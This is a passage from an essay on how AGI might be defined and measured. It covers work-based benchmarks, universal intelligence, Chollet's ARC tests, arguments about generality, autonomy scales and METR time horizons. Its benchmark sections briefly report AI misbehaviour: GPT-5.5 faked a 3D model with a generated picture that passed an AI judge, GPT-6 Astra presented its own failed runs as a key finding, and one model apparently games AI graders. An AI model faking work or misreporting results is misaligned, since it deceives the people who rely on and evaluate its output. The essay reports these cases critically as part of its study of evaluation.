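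Results on newer versions of the test are harder to interpret. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 6.2 percentage points on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal test of longer projects in consulting, finance and design. We can't infer from this gain how either model compares with a person. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 has an Elo rating of 1861 on GDPval-AA v2. An Elo rating is calculated from results against other competitors, so if they are all models, it doesn't show how any of them compares with a person.

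### Evidence on whole projects

Agents' Last Exam consists of computer-marked tasks based on projects that human experts had completed in 55 non-physical occupations. The announcement, quoted in *AI #172*, stresses that no humans judge the work. The benchmark therefore compares a system's work with requirements based on an expert's project, not with what other people produce under the same conditions. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 78.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 72.8 per cent, according to *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami* on the Polish technology site Tabletowo.

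But these scores include partial credit, so they are not the share of projects that the models finished. Scores are much lower on Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work in which a submission fails if it misses any requirement or contains a serious factual error. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 15 per cent of those assignments and Fable 5.2 passed 7.2 per cent. The legal work may be harder, but the scoring rule alone could produce a gap of this size. A system that meets each of ten independent requirements 80 per cent of the time will meet all ten only 11 per cent of the time.

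The Remote Labor Index comes closest to testing project completion from a client's point of view. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs collected real freelance projects for it in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the total value of the 240 projects at $144,000, an average of $600 each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

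The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index came out in October 2025, as Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by mid-2026. Some of the improvement is due to better harnesses, which let the newer models operate more than 30 professional programs on a virtual desktop and work for up to 24 hours, while a second agent criticised the results and sent them back for revision. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are newer than Fable 5, so the best current rate is probably higher.

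The models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so the length of the projects doesn't seem to explain the low scores. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours. The index also includes a lot of visual design, while GDPval's office tasks mostly don't. The index's low scores are therefore evidence about how well models do particular kinds of work, as well as how well they do whole projects in general.

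The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to agree with people about older models, then used it on two newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people accepted 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that it was supposed to model in 3D, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the 3D file. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them but not for deciding whether they match professionals. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, has a similar worry about GPT-6.2 Astra, which seems very good at producing work that AI graders like, although most user feedback has been negative. This is an impression from users' comments, not a measurement, but it is a good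 reason to check whether a person or an AI graded the work.

### Evidence on replacing workers

Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, has tested replaceability by trying to automate its own staff's work. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Epoch judged the work by the standards it applies to its employees.

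The best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised all of the work if an employee had handed it in. For one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a tight limit on the length of answers that 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Someone has to find a mistake like that before they can fix it, so meeting 65 per cent of the requirements needn't save 65 per cent of the time.

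*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in November. None met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

This is good evidence that the models could not take over these jobs at Epoch without help. It's weaker evidence about work in general, since Epoch is one small employer with unusual work. The standard may also be stricter than the one people face, because managers often let new employees revise a first draft, and the models had no chance to revise theirs. Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. Dropping such tasks keeps the test difficult, but a test of how much of a job a system can do has to include them.

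In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and designed a newsletter about upcoming park and water projects, based on public agendas from 201 local governments. Mollick thought the plan would have been impressive from a team of MBA students. He stopped the experiment before the business opened, and suspected he could make a real attempt at it with a few hours of human work a week. A system like this could leave an entrepreneur with much less to do, though it isn't a replacement for one.

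Tests like these can't show whether AI has displaced workers. That requires employment records and an estimate of how many people would have had the jobs without AI. Using AI can even create work. In a survey of 1,150 US workers cited by Jones, 40 per cent had received low-quality AI-generated work in the previous month that somebody then had to redo. Displacement may also come long after AI becomes capable of the work. Sarma and colleagues note that electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity in American manufacturing, though they expect software to spread faster. Low displacement so far is therefore weak evidence that AI can't do the work.

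### Arguments about the economic criterion

The criterion is attractive mainly because it is concrete. A client either accepts a floor plan or doesn't, and the result matters more to workers and governments than a score for mental rotation. Companies have made contracts depend on whether AGI exists. The criterion also avoids having to choose and weight abilities, since nobody designed the labour market to make AI look good or bad.

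4 gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* defends the economic reading against the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who compares general intelligence to phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists once used to explain burning. The blog post largely agrees that intelligence is a set of separate capabilities, but it argues that AGI still makes sense as a type of product, like the word processor. Word processors transformed office work without doing everything a 1960s secretary did. Similarly, AGI would be a machine that does enough intellectual tasks well enough for people to use it instead of hiring someone. This is a good defence of the term, but its weakness is that a product's success depends on the market as well as on the product.

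If AGI means a machine that employers use instead of hiring people, the same system could count towards AGI in one country and not in another because wages differ. Suppose a system can do a bookkeeper's work for $10 an hour, including the cost of checking it. Employers would have a reason to use it in a country where bookkeepers earn $30 an hour, but not in one where they earn $5. Task parity and project completion don't have this problem, as long as the graders ignore the price.

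The criterion also ignores abilities that people use without pay, such as bringing up children or maintaining a friendship. Its defenders can reply that many of these have paid equivalents, since nannies and counsellors need some of the same skills as parents and friends. This is a fair reply if jobs are only a sample of human abilities, as they were for Nilsson. It works less well for the charter, because a definition based on economic value gives little weight to badly paid care and none to unpaid care. The charter also refers to "systems", so many narrow machines could satisfy it together, whereas Nilsson wanted one machine that could learn any of the jobs.

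### Replaceability as a measure of organisation

Replaceability and displacement depend on how an employer arranges work as well as on what the system can do. At the engineering firm, the system could replace seven people because three others could check and sign everything. If checking had been slower, it would have replaced fewer. The Remote Labor Index also partly measures organisation, because Fable 5 worked under a critic that could send its work back, which is a simple form of management.

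One way to isolate capability is to put the system in a worker's place and change nothing else, which is roughly what Epoch did. This makes results easier to compare but probably underestimates what the technology can do. Many factory owners at first used an electric motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned, and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory.

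If the test allows an employer to reorganise, however, it also measures how well the employer reorganises. A firm with written procedures and quick checks might replace half its staff with a system that would be useless to a badly run competitor. Anyone who reports that AI can replace a worker therefore has to describe the workplace too, including who checks the system's output and who is responsible for its mistakes.

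## Learning to solve unfamiliar problems

Tests of paid work mostly measure what a system can already do. Some researchers think that general intelligence is instead the ability to acquire new skills. By this criterion, a system that does many jobs well could still have little general intelligence if it could not learn a job it had never trained for.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) uses chess to explain the distinction. A strong human player must have learned the game, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things, so a grandmaster's play is good evidence of intelligence. Deep Blue's play is not good evidence of intelligence, because its engineers worked out how to play and the program only follows their instructions.

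Training a program on data, instead of writing its rules by hand, doesn't remove the problem. Chollet describes a program that stores a vast number of game situations with a good move for each. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar one and plays the stored move. With enough data it could play any video game well, but it would have almost no ability to deal with anything new. Developers can therefore give a program skill at a known task through either built-in knowledge or training data. OpenAI Five, which played a restricted version of the video game Dota 2, had 45,000 years of practice and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

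A test of learning must therefore use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have prepared for. It also needs an exact account of what it measures, and there are two influential attempts to give one.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their "agent" can be anything that receives information and chooses actions, including a person or a fly. The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Nobody tells the agent what the goal is, so it has to work this out from the rewards. Its universal intelligence is

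Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses an action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
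- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter consider this preference for simplicity part of intelligence, so they want a measure that rewards it on average.

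Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can earn rewards only at chess, a fairly complex environment that has a tiny weight. A crude program that records which actions have earned rewards after each observation scores higher because it learns a little in almost every environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward.

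No computer could run AIXI, and nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore seeks a practical substitute. Legg and Hutter had suggested generating environments at random, trying the agent in each, and weighting the results by the length of each environment's program.

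### Dependence on the reference machine

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A specialist gets full marks in the simplest environment and nothing in the others, while a generalist gets half marks in all three.

| Environment | K | Weight, 2^(−K) | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
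| C | 5 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.25** | **0.20** |

The specialist scores higher, despite failing in two of the three environments. If the complexities were reversed, so that A had 5 bits and C had 2, the generalist would score higher, because its total would stay at 0.20 while the specialist's would fall to 0.03.

The complexities can change even if the environments don't, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for setting up a chessboard can describe chess in fewer bits than one without. Legg and Hutter measure K with a *reference machine*, a computer that can run any program but has its own language. Switching to another reference machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This difference is negligible for objects whose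 complexity is much greater than the translator's length. But it can still change how agents rank, because a change of only three bits multiplies or divides a weight by eight, which was enough to reverse the result above.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI can behave very badly with an unlucky choice of machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that with a bad choice, AIXI may never come to act optimally, however long it learns. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the idea of testing decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

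Some comparisons don't depend on the reference machine. If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, it gets the higher total on any machine, because every weight is positive. The choice of machine matters when each agent does better than the other in some environments. This is usually the case in arguments about AGI, since language models know more than any person, but people remember last week better than most models. Using universal intelligence to rank such agents therefore requires a further argument about which environments should count most.

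### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Legg and Hutter count only results. They accept that an enormous table of stored answers would be highly intelligent if it did well in enough environments. Chollet instead wants to allow for what a system already knew and how much practice it needed. He also thinks that intelligence can only be measured over a chosen *scope* of tasks, which for AGI should be the tasks people can learn. For one task and one course of training, his formula comes to

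value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over the possible courses of training and all the tasks in the scope. *Value* is how much we care about the task, and *skill* is the level the system has to reach. The other three quantities are amounts of information, measured relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough.

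- *Priors* are the relevant information the system has at the start.
- *Experience* is the relevant information it gets during training, leaving out anything it has already absorbed.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the part of the solution that can't be obtained from the system's initial state and the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly. It is zero if that program also works on the test.

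Suppose two systems take the same lessons and reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. Both have priors of 0.1. The fast learner takes in everything the first time, so its experience is 0.3, while the slow learner needs a lot of repetition, so its experience is 0.7. If value and skill are both 1, the fast learner scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5 and the slow learner scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.75.

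Oddly, Chollet's formula counts built-in knowledge against a system. A machine with all of medicine built in would score almost nothing on medical tasks, because it would have nothing left to learn. Most patients would still prefer it to a machine that could learn medicine quickly. Chollet doesn't present the formula as the only correct definition of intelligence. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, doubts that the everyday notion reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. Efficient learning matters especially for generality, because even a huge stock of skills won't cover tasks that nobody foresaw.

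It is also unclear when to start counting experience. What a language model learned from its training text is part of its priors if the system is the trained model, but the text is experience if the system is the procedure that trained it. A similar question arises for people, since an adult taking a test has already been shaped by evolution and a childhood. Nobody can calculate the quantities exactly either, for the same reason nobody can calculate K. Chollet therefore recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, using tests that need no more than *core knowledge*. This is the small set of assumptions about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that some developmental psychologists think people are born with.

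### From puzzles to games

Chollet designed such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. It consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape. The test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. Every puzzle has a different rule, and developers never see the private puzzles used for official scores.

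In 2020 the best competitor solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent that year. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, then scored much higher. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) introduced a harder set of puzzles in the same format, meant to be more difficult to solve by trying every combination. People took about 300 seconds to solve a typical new puzzle, compared with 30 for one from the original set.

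The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests, thinks developers have used large amounts of training to give models skill at these puzzles too, perhaps without meaning to. Its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a model can invent puzzles in the same style, check its own solutions and train on millions of them. The foundation's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched numbers to colours exactly as the ARC files do, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

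ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 simple video games. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and presses a key or clicks on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to work them out by exploring and plan how to win. Later levels combine lessons from earlier ones. Only 25 of the games are public. These are easier than the private games and mostly work differently, so practising on them should be of limited help.

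The designers also tried to make every game new. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. This test is a practical use of the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity, that things with a lot in common have a short joint description.

### Scoring by actions

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out how the foundation scores each level that a system completes:

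level score = (human baseline actions ÷ system's actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25 per cent and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. The maximum for a level is 115 per cent, so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. (The equation in the technical report caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow 132 per cent.) Later levels count for more, so a system that completes only the first four of a game's five levels can't get more than 67 per cent for that game. A total of 25 per cent could therefore mean that a system finished every level with twice as many actions as people, or that it was as efficient as people but usually got stuck early.

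Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason or run calculations without limit between them. The score therefore measures how much experience a system needs, which is close to what Chollet had in mind, but it leaves out the cost of computing. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the 55 games used for testing commercial models cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished.

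Those players were 458 members of the public, whom ARC Prize tested in San Francisco for *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. About ten people tried each game without having seen it before, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two finished it. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but found that it depended too much on luck.

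In ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games, people finished only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent, so its description of the games as 100 per cent solvable by humans is easy to misread. In one game, only 2 of 14 players finished. The baseline for each level also leaves out anyone who got stuck on it. A system that scores 100 per cent has therefore done much better than the typical person in the study, who would have left more than half of the games unfinished.

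When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. About six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on its harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with the more helpful harness, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

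### Why a top score does not prove AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It regards Astra's result as a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, and it warned at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI. The games all have fixed rules, definite goals and the same small grid. Someone who learns them quickly may not be as quick to learn how to run a restaurant, where the rules change and the goal isn't always clear.

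The score differs from the definition in two more ways. A game takes people minutes, and the testers stopped anyone who went over half an hour, so ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a player still has the skill a week later. Keeping a skill that long takes the kind of lasting memory that GPT-5 lacked. The score also counts only from the first move of the game, so it measures the experience in Chollet's formula but not the priors, and can't show how much practice a model had with similar games during training. The private games reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

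ARC Prize is now exploring how to test open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself. No single test can cover every skill a person could learn, so it is reasonable to introduce a harder test whenever a machine passes the old one, as long as the definition stays the same. A sceptic might still complain about the changing tests, and a test of innovation would also be open to the objection raised against stricter definitions of AGI, that most people would fail it.

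### Whether generality is relative to a distribution of tasks

Universal intelligence depends on a choice of weights, and Chollet's measure depends on a choice of scope and values. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar argues that no definition can avoid such choices. He lists nine requirements for AGI:

- success on a broad range of tasks
- adapting to a task with limited practice
- doing better on new tasks because of earlier ones
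- combining skills
- coping with small changes to a task
- pursuing goals stated in general terms
- benefiting from tools
- knowing how likely it is to succeed
- keeping within set constraints

He assumes that all nine concern averages or failure rates over a *distribution* of tasks, meaning how likely each task is to come up, and that the system has a limited budget. He then proves a series of theorems.

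According to the central theorem, the same system can be an AGI under one distribution and not under another. The proof takes one task the system does well and one it does badly, then compares a distribution containing only the first with a distribution containing only the second. The proof is valid, but nobody would call a system general because it did well at one task. It shows that the choice of distribution can matter, but leaves open whether sensible choices would lead to different verdicts.

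A related theorem shows that, across all possible distributions over a finite list of tasks, a system's lowest average score is its score on its worst task. Majumdar's inference that no standard of AGI can be independent of the distribution is too strong, because a system that scores at least 0.6 on every task will average at least 0.6 under any distribution. An average of at least 0.6 under every distribution could therefore serve as a standard, although a system would fail it by scoring below 0.6 on a single task.

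Majumdar also argues that AGI is fragile because an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can make a system lose that status. But his proof needs a change larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. Suppose the definition allows failure on 10 per cent of tasks, and a system fails on 4 per cent. Even the most efficient change would have to shift more than 6 per cent of the total probability from tasks the system can do to tasks it can't. Only a system already at the limit could lose its status through an arbitrarily small change. The theorem on robustness makes a similar mistake. It says that a system can't be robust if some change, such as rewording the tasks, makes it do worse on any share of them. This follows only if the definition tolerates no failures. If the definition allows failure on 5 per cent of tasks, a system can still meet it after a change that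 makes it do worse on 1 per cent.

The theorem on transfer states that the expected gap between a system's average score on *n* practice tasks and its average over the whole distribution is at most √(2I/n), where *I* is the amount of information the trained system contains about the practice tasks. With 200 tasks and an *I* of 1, the limit is 0.1. Majumdar concludes that if *I* is small, good results on the practice tasks can't establish that a system will do well more widely. The inequality implies the opposite, since a smaller *I* means a lower limit on the gap.

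Two more theorems concern whether anyone can verify that a system is an AGI. Majumdar argues that no finite number of observations can do this for every distribution. This is true of borderline cases, because a finite number of observations can't reliably distinguish a failure rate just above the limit from one just below it. Clearer cases are much easier to judge. In 300 randomly chosen tasks, a system with a 5 per cent failure rate will fail about 15, and one with a 15 per cent failure rate will fail about 45.

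Majumdar's last main result is that no program can always decide correctly, from an agent's description, whether the agent is an AGI. He infers that a system can't reliably certify itself either. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns programs that may run forever, whereas his agents have limited budgets. With a finite list of tasks, an examiner could run each agent on all of them. With an infinite list, his conclusion might still hold, but it would need a different proof. Even then, the result would rule out only a method that works for every agent. Rice's theorem also implies that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program sorts lists correctly, yet programmers regularly prove that particular sorting programs do.

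Majumdar argues that claims about AGI must specify a distribution of tasks, and he calls it a category error to predict when AGI will arrive without specifying one. But ordinary claims can hold without an exact distribution. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on office work, 0.8 on science and 0.4 on advice about repairs, and the pass mark is an average of 0.6. The system passes under every distribution in which repairs make up no more than half of the tasks. People who accept that limit can say that the system passes, even if they disagree about the rest of the distribution.

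The claim has no definite truth value if it holds under some of the distributions that people find reasonable and fails under others. This often happens with current AI because its abilities are uneven. Majumdar's demand is therefore good advice for anyone announcing that AGI has arrived, but his theorems don't show that the announcement would be meaningless.

### Whether any intelligence is general

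Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, says that even people lack general intelligence. In a talk reported by Columbia Engineering, he said that humans are "highly specialized" and seem general to themselves because they don't notice the problems they cannot imagine. He called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast in December 2025, according to The Decoder. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had made a fundamental category error.

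Chollet gives some good evidence for LeCun's premise. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, probably because our ancestors had to find their way around. When asked for the longest route instead, people do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They fit flat shapes together easily and solid ones with more difficulty, but can barely do it at all in four dimensions.

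But Chollet keeps the word "general" and treats it as a matter of degree. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb better than most, although nobody is fit enough to survive on the surface of Venus. Human bodies and minds evolved to deal with a limited set of problems but turned out to be useful for much more, including skydiving and algebra.

The main weakness in LeCun's argument is that it treats "general" as if it meant "universal". In ordinary use, the word means covering a wide range, as in "general store". According to the *no free lunch theorem*, all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight, so no intelligence can be universal in that sense. Legg and Hutter escape the theorem by giving simple environments more weight, and Chollet does so by limiting the scope to tasks that matter to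 people. Anyone who describes people as generally intelligent also favours some problems over others, usually without thinking about it.

LeCun is also only partly right about the limits of our imagination. We can describe the problem of finding the longest route and write a program that solves it better than we could by eye. Chollet accepts that tools and cooperation make people more general, though he thinks that even with them people are far from universal.

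LeCun disagrees less with supporters of AGI than his language suggests, since he believes that machines can reach human-level intelligence and some of the dispute is about what to call the goal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes to replace AGI with the ability to learn important tasks quickly, including tasks that people can't do. This is close to Chollet's view without the comparison with humans. However, someone still has to choose the scope by deciding which tasks are important.

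The disagreement about current systems is more substantial. The Decoder reports that in 2026 LeCun denied that language models are intelligent, on the grounds that real intelligence is shown by solving new problems without any prior training. Taken literally, this would exclude people, who bring years of practice with objects and space to any puzzle. A fairer requirement is to solve problems unlike those met in training. Astra's results on the private games are strong evidence that a language model can do this in a small, orderly environment, but much weaker evidence that it can do so when problems take months or have no clear goal.

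## Autonomy

When a problem takes months or has no clear goal, there may be nobody to tell the system what to do next. Some definitions of AGI therefore require *autonomy*, which has at least four meanings.

- *Working without step-by-step help*: someone gives the system a task, and it does the rest by itself.
- *Sustaining long tasks*: the system keeps making progress for days or weeks, remembers its decisions and fixes its mistakes.
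- *Setting its own subgoals*: given a goal, the system works out the intermediate steps.
- *Choosing its own final goals*: the system decides what to aim for in the first place.

A system can have some of these without the others. For example, a dishwasher runs without help but sets no subgoals. A route planner can divide a journey into stages but can't drive any of them. Lassiter and Bent use "autonomy" only for the capacity to operate without external guidance. From here on, *autonomy* means how far a system can choose steps, correct errors and finish work without human help. This definition covers everything on the list except choosing final goals.

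### An oracle and a tireless agent

Two imaginary systems help show how much autonomy general intelligence requires. One is an oracle that answers any question correctly but does nothing else. The other is an agent that matches a company's payments to its invoices day and night for ten years without help, but has no other skills.

The tireless agent can work without help for a decade, but it is clearly not generally intelligent, so autonomy alone isn't enough. The oracle is harder to classify. It can explain how to treat a rare disease or design a bridge, and it would pass any written exam, but it has never treated a patient or built anything.

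The ease of turning the oracle into an agent is a reason to consider it generally intelligent. A short program could describe the situation to the oracle, ask what to do next, carry out the answer and repeat. The program would add hardly any intelligence, so nearly all of the agent's intelligence must already have been in the oracle. This argument assumes that the program can describe the situation well enough. If a person has to notice that a bridge is cracking before anyone asks the oracle about it, part of the ability belongs to the person.

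The argument is also weaker for real systems, because they make mistakes. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and one wrong step ruins the project, it will finish a project of 100 steps only 37 per cent of the time. If it also corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, it will finish 90 per cent of the time. Good answers to single questions are therefore weak evidence that a system can complete a long task.

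The ability to set subgoals is the strongest candidate for a requirement of general intelligence. If someone else has to break an unfamiliar problem into manageable parts, the system has solved only the parts. Even the oracle needs this ability to answer a question such as how to halve a factory's energy bill. For much the same reason, a system must be able to work without step-by-step help, at least while it is thinking.

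Whether AGI must be able to sustain long tasks depends on which tasks the definition includes. METR's working definition includes projects lasting months, so a system must sustain the equivalent of months of human work to qualify. Chen and colleagues' argument in *Nature* relies on conversation and exams, which don't require such sustained work.

Choosing final goals has the weakest claim to be a criterion for general intelligence. An accountant who does whatever clients ask is no less intelligent than one who picks her own projects. She may need to see that a client's plan would defeat its purpose, but the oracle could see this too, if asked. Researchers have long disagreed about whether even an agent needs goals of its own. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists seven definitions of agents, including one from 1997 that refers to an agent's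 "own agenda" and one from 1999 that refers to its "design objectives".

### Definitions that include autonomy

OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous" but doesn't define the term. Since the charter is about outperforming people at work, the natural reading is that the systems can finish jobs without step-by-step help. On that reading, the oracle would not count as AGI until someone connected it to tools, even though it would know more than all the workers it was compared with.

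Goertzel and Pennachin's "autonomous self-control" could mean anything from deciding what to think about next to choosing one's own purposes. If it means choosing purposes, a machine that could do everything a person can, but only on request, would not be an AGI. It is strange for a definition of intelligence to exclude such a machine, though reasonable for a definition of an artificial person.

### Definitions that keep it separate

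"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy separately from capability. People do everything themselves at level 0, and at levels 1 to 5 AI serves in turn as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. A consultant does substantial work but only when someone asks, and an expert leads the work while people give it feedback. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but the scale describes how people use a system, so the same model could be a consultant in one office and a collaborator in another.

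Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. *Efficacy* is the power to affect the surroundings, and it counts for more in the physical world than in a simulation. *Goal complexity* runs from a single, simple goal to goals that involve balancing many subgoals. *Generality* runs from a single task to everything people can do with their minds. The table gives the ratings of four systems.

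| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car has the most autonomy of the four but less generality than either chatbot. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but a rating that made a driverless car more general than ChatGPT would be hard to defend. This is good evidence that autonomy and generality are different properties.

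However, the autonomy scale mixes what a system can do with what it is allowed to do. At level 2, the person in charge must stay engaged and be ready to take over, while at level 5 the system performs every task with no oversight or control. A company could move its system up the scale by removing human supervision, even if the quality of the work got worse. A test of intelligence shouldn't raise a system's score for that reason, but this is less of a problem for regulators, the scale's intended users, who need to know how closely people are watching a system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't treat level 5 as something to aim for, except in a tightly contained system.

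The top level of goal complexity has a similar problem. It combines interpreting vague instructions, which any good employee can do, with generating new goals without limit, which few employers would want.

### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measurements of what AI can do without help come from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50 per cent time horizon*, the length of tasks that an AI system completes half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to do it, regardless of how long the AI takes.

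METR therefore has to time people first. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid them extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

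The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically made about four attempts at each task. For 29 per cent of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid measurements and used an expert's figure instead.

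An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program marks the results. METR also checks for runs in which the agent cheated. Finally, it fits a curve to each agent's results:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, and *p* is the agent's probability of success. The number α reflects the agent's overall ability, and β determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. This is a *logistic* curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones.

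When β is about 0.69, the formula simplifies to

p = 1 ÷ (1 + t/h)

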